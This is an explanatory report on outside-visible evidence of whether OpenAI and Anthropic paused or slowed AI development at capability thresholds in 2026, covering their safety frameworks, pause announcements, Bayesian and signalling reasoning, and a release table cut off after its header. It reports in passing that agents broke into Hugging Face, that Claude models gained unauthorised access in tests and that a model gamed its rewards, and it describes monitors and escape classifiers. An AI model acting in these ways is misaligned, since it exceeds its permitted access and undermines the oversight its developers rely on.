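# Outside-visible signs that an AI developer has paused or slowed at a capability threshold

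## What a pause at a capability threshold is and how an outsider can judge one

A pause at a capability threshold happens when an AI developer stops some part of its work because a model has reached, or may have reached, a level of ability that the developer had marked in advance as dangerous. The level might be the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, or to do AI research fast enough to change the pace of the field. Developers set these levels in safety frameworks, which are their published policies on dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the features they share.

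For years, pauses at a capability threshold appeared only in policy documents. OpenAI and then Anthropic announced training pauses in August and September 2026. Outsiders cannot enter the data centres where training happens and have not used the models being trained. A rival deciding whether to slow down too, or a government deciding whether to intervene, has to rely on whatever evidence becomes public, and first has to know exactly what the developer might have stopped.

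### The stages of making a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It starts as a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. This can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is not yet very good at completing tasks.

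In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL runs carry a risk that pretraining mostly lacks, because the model executes code, uses tools and may have network access. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had counted frontier RL runs among its highest-risk workloads for this reason.

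Alongside these two big jobs, researchers run small experiments, training small models or training large ones briefly, to find out which data and methods are worth a full run. Internal use, in which staff use models to write code and help with the research, often starts long before customers get them. Release, when the developer opens the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, usually comes last.

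Any one of these stages can stop while the others continue. A developer that halts pretraining can keep running RL on its existing model, which may go on improving for months, and one that halts RL can still pretrain the next model. Cancelling a release doesn't require any change to training, experiments or internal use. If the developer bans internal use of its best model, training can continue, though researchers lose an assistant that may now do a good part of their work. Small experiments are the hardest stage to see from outside and perhaps the most important for later progress, since they produce the ideas for the next big run. By continuing them, a developer could halt every large run for three months and still end up with a better training recipe and plenty of available chips.

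OpenAI's stop in August 2026 was partial in this way. The company halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) went ahead. Saying only that "OpenAI paused training" would be true, but it would leave out most of what a rival would want to know, such as which runs stopped and for how long.

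### Pause, slowdown and release hold

In a pause, a developer stops a named activity, such as one training run, for a stated or open-ended time. In a slowdown, the developer's best models, released or not, improve more slowly. In a release hold, the developer keeps a finished model from the public but may continue development and internal use.

A pause does not necessarily cause a slowdown. Suppose a developer that builds a clearly better model every 26 weeks stops all its RL runs for two weeks. If nothing else useful happens in that time, the cycle stretches to 28 weeks and the rate of improvement over that cycle falls by about 7 per cent. If the researchers run small experiments instead and the chips go to pretraining, the loss may be close to zero. The effect depends on whether the stopped activity was the bottleneck, which outsiders rarely know.

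A developer can also slow down without choosing to pause, because chips arrive late, a large run fails, or a method that worked for two years stops producing gains. Whether a developer "slowed at a threshold" therefore depends on both whether its pace fell and whether the threshold was the reason, and evidence for one may not help establish the other.

A release hold is the easiest of these to notice, because customers are waiting. It is weak evidence about pace, since the company may still be using the unreleased model to help build its successor. A company can also announce a pause while its overall pace is rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, weeks after Anthropic's pause, that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate.

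### What OpenAI has to do at its Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas of danger (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

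OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Alongside this definition, OpenAI says to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

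That is partly a promise to pause, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the standard, which it can do by writing a document. Another passage does require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. It is unclear from the wording whether "development" covers only the model that crossed the threshold or also its successors. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

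Astra was the first model to test this. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model and was pausing only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level. Nobody can put a single date on the crossing, because an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reaches such findings by "holistic judgment" of test results and other evidence, and 25 days passed between "cannot rule out" and "meets". This is awkward for outsiders, because most of the comparisons they would like to make are between the periods before and after the crossing.

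OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models got this far, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. (Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.) OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, deals with legal duties in Europe and California and leaves the older framework in use. The 2025 text is therefore the standard for judging what OpenAI did in August.

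A different kind of gate may replace it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run, and added that it was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply to each run, whatever the model's rating.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

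Anthropic used to make a plainer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. An outsider could infer that if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would either stop or break its word.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that dropped the unconditional pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still gives the reasoning for this change. Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability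 to do safety research and so to do any good. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is serious, but it rests on the assumption that the other developers would press on, and a believable pause by one leading developer is among the few things that might change their minds. Nobody knows whether the old pledge could ever have had that effect, but the rewrite certainly removed a prediction that outsiders could have checked.

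In its place, Anthropic made two promises that depend on its competitors. Both apply when it has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation holds. Outsiders will almost always lack that information. Anthropic can also pause in any other circumstances, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in its April notes on version 3.1.

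Crossing a capability threshold at Anthropic no longer implies a pause. It leads to more security work, fuller logging of the company's AI development, alignment testing, and published risk reports with outside review, all of which the company can do without slowing development.

### A threshold made of speed

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research since February. Version 3.0 described it as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either how fast AI abilities improve or how much each researcher gets done, and in April Anthropic settled on the first. By version 3.4, the definition no longer mentions calendar years. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Failing that, the company counts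 the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

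In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency of training methods, so the "effective" scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two normal years, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means growing by a factor of 81 in one year, not 18. This requires a good deal more than doubling what researchers produce, because twice the input does not generally give twice the progress.

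The doubling test concerns the pace of the company's progress, so a real slowdown would lower the quantity that Anthropic is measuring. Most capability thresholds instead concern what a model can do, and a model that has learned to break into hardened systems keeps that ability however slowly its successors arrive. The July revision addressed a related case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count as meeting the threshold.

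OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for the same danger. It rates a model Critical for self-improvement if the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The baselines differ, so the two companies' numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, an outsider who learned that a laboratory's rate of progress had doubled would know that it might be over Anthropic's threshold and far from meeting OpenAI's second test.

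In November 2026 Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares two of the company's documents from that month. In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it based this finding on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But because the finding was not tied to a particular model, outsiders cannot judge a pause by asking whether Anthropic stopped training that model. The threshold may also have been met earlier than Anthropic's account suggests, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it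 plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it.

### An earlier answer to the competitor problem

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, had already proposed a way to address the difficulty that Anthropic cited in February. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work. All of them study the dangerous capability and resume work once adequate safety measures are in place. The paper describes increasingly strict versions, from voluntary pausing under public pressure, through a contract among developers and a single shared auditor, to a legal requirement.

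A shared pause removes much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. It doesn't remove the need for trust, and probably increases it, because a developer that secretly continues while its rivals have stopped gains more than it would in an open race. Each participant would need some way to tell whether the others had stopped. In the voluntary version, with no auditor, they would have to rely on outward signs.

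### How much a sign should move a belief

Suppose an outsider sees something that looks like a slowdown. How far should it shift their opinion? Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the developer has slowed, as judged before seeing the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two possibilities predict the sign:

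likelihood ratio = P(sign | slowed) ÷ P(sign | not slowed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio of 1 means that the sign is worthless for this question, however dramatic it looks.

Suppose an outsider sees one sign, which is that eight months pass without a new flagship model. The numbers in this example are invented. Before the gap, the outsider thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the developer has slowed, which is odds of 1 to 3. They estimate that a gap this long would occur 80 per cent of the time if the developer had slowed and 40 per cent of the time if it had not, since companies also hold models back for commercial reasons or because they lack the chips to serve them to customers. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. The posterior odds are therefore 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40 per cent.

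So the gap moved the outsider from 25 per cent to 40. That is something, but they should still bet against a slowdown.

If a slowdown were certain to produce the gap, so that the 80 per cent became 100, the answer would rise only to about 45 per cent. If instead such gaps hardly ever happened without a slowdown, so that the 40 per cent became 5 with the 80 per cent unchanged, the ratio would rise to 16 and the answer to 84 per cent. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a sign would have appeared anyway than whether it is what a slowdown would look like.

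The rule also applies when a sign fails to appear. If a new flagship had come out within the eight months, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third, and the outsider's estimate would have dropped from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. With these numbers, an ordinary release is stronger evidence against a slowdown than the gap is for one.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Likelihood ratios for several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent of each other, both given that the developer slowed and given that it didn't. A company's blog post, its chief executive's interview and a newspaper story about both may all come from one decision, which would make them close to a single sign. It is also easy to shift from one hypothesis to another without noticing. An announcement that a company has stopped a certain RL run may be good evidence that it stopped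 that run but almost no evidence that its models are improving more slowly.

### What a sign costs, and to whom

A developer that wants to look cautious can produce some signs of a slowdown on purpose, which makes those signs more likely to appear when no slowdown has occurred. Economists commonly analyze this kind of problem as Michael Spence did in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He considered employers who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones, and asked when a qualification could reveal the difference.

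In Spence's simplest example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Reaching a level *y* of education costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker *y*/2, in effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everybody else, so reaching *y*\* raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive worker won't get the education if *y*\* is more than 1. The more productive worker will get it if *y*\*/2 is less than 1, so *y*\* must be less than 2. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing.

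A costly signal is evidence that an AI company has paused only if a company still racing ahead would give up more by sending it. Suppose a company gives a billion dollars to safety research. This reveals little about whether it has paused, because the gift costs the same either way. Now suppose the company leases a large part of its training chips to an unrelated firm for six months. A company that has halted its big runs gives up little, since the chips would otherwise stand idle, while one that is secretly still training gives up the thing it most needs.

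Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought this line of thought to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They sorted costly signals by how the sender pays. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink a cost at the outset, take on a cost that falls due in instalments later, or pay up front for something whose cost it can recover over time, depending on how it behaves. One of their cases was Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which they read as a costly signal of restraint. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison did not flatter OpenAI.)

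The reading is fair in that Anthropic gave up an early lead in the market, which a company bent on getting there first would not have done. But the hold signalled restraint only about release, and Anthropic could go on improving the model throughout. The company's old pledge also shows a weakness in hand-tying. A public commitment is only as strong as the consequences of withdrawing it, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment by publishing a new version with its reasons attached. The withdrawal presumably drew some criticism, but evidently no more than Anthropic could bear.

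To judge a pause, it helps to ask who produces each sign and how hard or risky it would be to fake. A developer can write a blog post about caution or revise its framework in an afternoon. Even a statement that is easy to write can be informative if a falsehood would have consequences. Anthropic's statement about its threshold in November appeared in a filing for investors, who can sue over a material misstatement, so it carried more weight than the same words would have on social media. Other signs require the developer to give something up, as when it leases chips to someone else or keeps a finished product off the market while competitors sell theirs. The developer has little control over still other signs, such as the scores independent testers obtain from its public models, suppliers' accounts, and what former employees choose to say.

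A hard-to-fake sign is one that a developer that had not slowed would find difficult or impossible to produce. Such a sign guards against deception but not coincidence, and both affect the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the developer had not slowed. For example, an AI company would find it very hard to falsify a utility's record of a data centre's electricity use. Yet the load could fall because of a fault in the cooling system, and it could stay level through a complete halt in training if the company used the same chips to serve customers.

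## Announcements by the developers

Almost everything outsiders know about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies that paused. OpenAI described its own in three posts between 7 August and 1 September. Anthropic published a long post on 31 August, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published essays in September and at the end of November. Between the two essays, the company sold shares to the public for the first time. Most of the pausing had little to do with capability thresholds, and the public usually heard about it late.

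### OpenAI's August

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company shut down part of its research while it rebuilt its defences. It took several weeks to tell the public how much research it had shut down.

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. In a post the next day, it announced only the partial stop to work on that model, without mentioning a halt to RL on its newest models. The company gave reporters a broader version. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

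OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August and described it in the past tense, so it must have started by 4 August, two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. When OpenAI published its post about pausing some work on one model, it therefore either had a wider pause under way or had just ended one.

The best-known pause of the summer therefore probably wasn't a pause at a capability threshold. In the August post OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the two weeks as following the Hugging Face incident, which fits the dates. The threshold explains a narrower stop, to the Astra work that didn't meet the new controls, and OpenAI gave very little detail about it. On 18 August a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move into more secure environments, with priority given to safety and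 alignment work (alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend). OpenAI did not say how many workloads were waiting, or what share of the total they made up.

The company also disclosed an earlier, blunter measure. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped inference (running a trained model to get output) on frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time. RL depends on inference, so this may be how the two-week pause began, though OpenAI did not connect the two.

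In August OpenAI said that its largest planned RL run was on hold. In September it said that on 28 August it had restarted a large run it had paused. If these are the same run, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI interrupted it or delayed starting it. This matters because a developer can delay a start for ordinary reasons, such as late chips, and later describe the delay as restraint. OpenAI also said that the larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back did not keep the existing Astra from customers. Customers got Astra on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI said it had also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release, but did not say by how much.

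Readers of the August post could also have concluded that small-scale work was carrying on as usual, since OpenAI said that such work continued during the hold. On 1 September the company said that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. These statements can both be true of a laboratory with many small runs, but by then outsiders' understanding of what had stopped had changed twice in under four weeks. OpenAI did not name pretraining in any of the three posts as something it had stopped. If pretraining continued, the company may have lost much less than "two-week pause" suggests.

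### Anthropic's August

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described what the company had stopped in response.

Anthropic had halted outside evaluators' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also stopped using "higher-risk" RL environments on unreleased models for "several weeks" while it built a classifier, a program to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the software in which the model attempts them. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending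 human review or a better classifier.

The post gives no start date for the RL stop, and no end date for the environments still waiting for review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) places the stop after the July incidents. If it began when Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, most of it lasted no more than four and a half weeks. It could have begun earlier, since Anthropic knew about the incidents before it disclosed them.

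The scope of the pause is just as hard to determine. Anthropic decided which environments counted as higher-risk and did not say how many there were. Its remark that "the majority of RL has resumed" is puzzling, because if only a risky minority of environments had stopped, the majority would not have needed to resume. The higher-risk category may have been large, or Anthropic may have worded the sentence loosely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused "training of unreleased models", a much broader pause than Anthropic had claimed. On 1 September, the day after the post, the company released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

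Further down the same post, Anthropic described interruptions from earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was building environments faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL, and stopped developing most new product features. Training on the existing environments could presumably continue during the freeze, but the freeze and the staff changes together look at least as likely to have slowed the company as the August stop that made the headlines. Anthropic attributed these earlier measures to quality control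 and security, not to a capability threshold.

The company acknowledged that it expected outsiders to check little of this. It distinguished pacing within a company, meaning decisions to put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field. It wrote that pacing across the field should be "legible and verifiable", but classed its own recent actions as pacing within a company.

### A call to slow down, and a prospectus

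On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a large group of badly aligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

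Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so they could check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made that difficult. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

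The essay suggests that Anthropic itself was speeding up. Its author, who ran the company, said that AI had begun to help build its successors there as well, and he announced no cut in the company's rate of progress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, still agreed to the proposal within hours. Agreeing that quickly was easy because the plan did not yet require anything of them.

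Six weeks later, on 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as a company must before it sells shares to the American public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic did not intend to pace the frontier alone. In his reading, the core of the business plan was to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. He also thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

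Much of the weight of such filings comes from investors' right to sue over material misstatements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can also sue over omissions that make a registration statement misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Statements of opinion or expectation are harder to challenge. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out wrong, although a company can still be liable if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading.

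In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, based on expected progress. Eight days earlier, it had told the news site TechCrunch that current models had not crossed the threshold but future ones might soon, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) Anthropic's policy treats an expected doubling of the pace of progress as enough to meet the threshold, so the earlier statement was already close to saying that it had been met.

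A lawsuit could in principle test whether Anthropic held that expectation in November, using internal emails and forecasts that journalists cannot demand. But companies have a reason to overstate dangers in a registration statement, since investors who were warned of a risk cannot easily complain about it later. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took the acceleration seriously, weaker evidence of how large the acceleration was, and no evidence of a pause.

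### The November delay and the proposed speed limit

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, saying that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was "primarily" to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he did not tie it to the threshold that the company had declared met three weeks earlier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage about the delay.

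He wrote this on November 30, when the original start date had already arrived. The public still learned of this delay at least a month before it ended, which is better than in August.

The same essay produced some confusing headlines. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the training delay for the Associated Press. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a separate measure, a hold on the general release of new frontier models. The summary attached to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) merged the two into a six-week release delay. Anyone who took that summary literally would look for the effect in the wrong place, because a delay in starting pretraining would show up in a model's release only many months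 later, if at all.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, between an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months by which he put American models ahead of Chinese ones, and roughly a tenth or less of the extra year or two he had hoped for in September. These comparisons assume that starting one job six weeks late makes later models six weeks late, which isn't necessarily true.

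Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. As Parekh summarises it, frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The duty to assess risk at the start of training may be the most useful of these for detecting a slowdown, because it would leave a dated record of each start. Congress has not adopted any of the proposals, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside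 Anthropic.

The most novel proposal is a speed limit, under which a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

A rough calculation shows how the two versions differ. Suppose a new model lets researchers work one and a half times as fast as the old one does (the figure is invented). Each day they spend on the old model, they make two-thirds of the progress they could have made, so they lose a third of a day. Anthropic's 14 days would then have set it back a little under five days per generation of models, and the legal version would set it back 20 to 30. The loss grows with the gap between the old model and the new one, so the rule would slow research most when AI was speeding it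 up the most, which is presumably what the rule is meant to do.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had obeyed the 14-day rule. The period starts when training ends, and developers don't usually announce that date. If Anthropic releases a model three weeks after training ends, the 14 days will have passed before the public knows the model exists.

### Which statements could anyone have shown to be false?

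The table lists what each company said it had stopped.

| What stopped | Length given | What continued | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier inference with code execution or internet tools in research clusters | None; partial return "fairly quickly" | Not stated | 18 August, after a partial restart |
| OpenAI: RL on latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, no dates | Not stated | 18 August, after it ended |
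| OpenAI: Astra work short of the new security standard | From about 7 August, no end date | Astra work that met the standard | 7 August, near the start |
| OpenAI: largest RL run | Until 28 August, no start date | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | 18 August, during the hold |
| Anthropic: cyber tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" for its own tests; none for outside ones | Not stated | 31 August, after they resumed |
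| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | "Several weeks", no dates | Apparently, other RL | 31 August, after most RL resumed |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Sale of existing models | 30 November, during the delay |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until misuse safeguards improve | Not stated | 30 November, during the hold |

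A leaked log of an RL job running on 1 August would not have disproved OpenAI's two-week pause. OpenAI gave no dates, so the job could have run just before or after the pause. It could also have been for a research model that OpenAI never intended to deploy, which the pause did not cover.

OpenAI said on 18 August that its largest RL run was on hold, and later that the run restarted on the 28th. A log showing the run in progress on 20 August would have shown this to be false. An outsider could not have obtained the log without help. But anyone inside the company who can see the training schedule can refute a false claim that gives dates for a particular run, so a company that was lying would have to rely on all of them to keep quiet.

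Anthropic's August statement is much harder to contradict, because a company could have written it whether it had switched off three environments for 15 days or stopped most of its RL for a month. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, which is no easier to contradict. The stop to Astra work that didn't meet the new controls has a date, but OpenAI both set the standard and decided which work met it.

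Anthropic would contradict its November delay only if it began pretraining its next model before January. A later start would be consistent with the delay because, as Johnson reports, Amodei reserved the right to extend it if safety and security had not improved enough. "Next model" is also somewhat ambiguous, since developers train fairly large models as experiments and Anthropic would decide whether a given training run counted.

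A developer's specific statements can also be wrong without being dishonest. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, it found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed this in a later assessment, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. It also retracted part of its July explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. Outsiders could not have corrected the number of incidents from public information.

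### Safeguards as a cost

Both companies also announced new safeguards, which might serve as costly signs of restraint. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though this varied widely between workloads.

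That is a real expense, and it recurs for as long as the monitoring does. How much would it slow the company down? Take the extreme case in which everything OpenAI computes is monitored inference, so that the same research needs 1.2 times the computing power. If the company's supply triples each year, the rate in Anthropic's own illustration of a normal year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in about two months:

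log(1.2) ÷ log(3) ≈ 0.17 years

The monitoring therefore delays OpenAI once, by at most two months. The actual delay must be shorter, because much of the computing is pretraining and other work that the 20 per cent estimate doesn't cover.

OpenAI's spending on monitors is also a poor signal in Spence's sense. The employers in Spence's model could see who had the qualification, but outsiders can't see whether OpenAI pays for its monitors. The expense also doesn't clearly separate a company that has slowed from one that hasn't. A developer racing ahead would pay more in total because it would have more activity to watch. But it would also get more in return, since monitors catch models that cheat in training and may prevent another embarrassing break-in. So a company that wanted to go fast and had just had a bad scare would likely monitor heavily.

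Customers can check some of Astra's safeguards for themselves. OpenAI warned in September that the model would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The company will lose some customers over these restrictions. The safeguards show caution about how people use a finished model, but outsiders can't tell from them how fast OpenAI is developing its models.

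### Publicity before a share sale

Sceptics attribute these announcements to commercial motives. Nolan pointed out that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings when they announced their training pauses, and that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Gizmodo accused them of offering mostly empty support for global guardrails while continuing their own development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it, after two profitable quarters and ahead of a share offering. A slowdown that applies to every developer tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader.

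The companies reply that delay costs them money. OpenAI cited the setback to its research, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that the delay should be considered together with Anthropic's other sacrifices, especially moving many researchers from improving models to safety work. These losses are probably real, but neither company has published an amount for the pauses, so outsiders cannot tell how large the losses were.

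The timing of these announcements doesn't fit very well with the theory that the pauses were for publicity. A company that stopped training to impress investors would presumably announce it at once, but OpenAI said nothing about its RL pause until it was over. Anthropic gave its August stop a short passage in the middle of a very long post. It announced its most definite concession, the pretraining delay, 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them. It is unclear whether Anthropic had already decided on the delay when investors were buying, because Amodei said only that the decision was recent.

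Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the November essay. The rise may have had other causes, or buyers may have thought that a more careful Anthropic was less likely to suffer a disaster or a crackdown. But if announcing a delay raises a company's share price, a company that does not intend to slow down would gain just as much from the same announcement.

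## Model release dates and public test scores

OpenAI and Anthropic gave few dates for what they stopped in August, but model releases have public dates, and outside testers usually have scores within weeks. If a pause set a company back, its next model should come out later than usual or be weaker than its past record would suggest.

### Two years of flagship releases

The table lists the leading general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since February 2025. The dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

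| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
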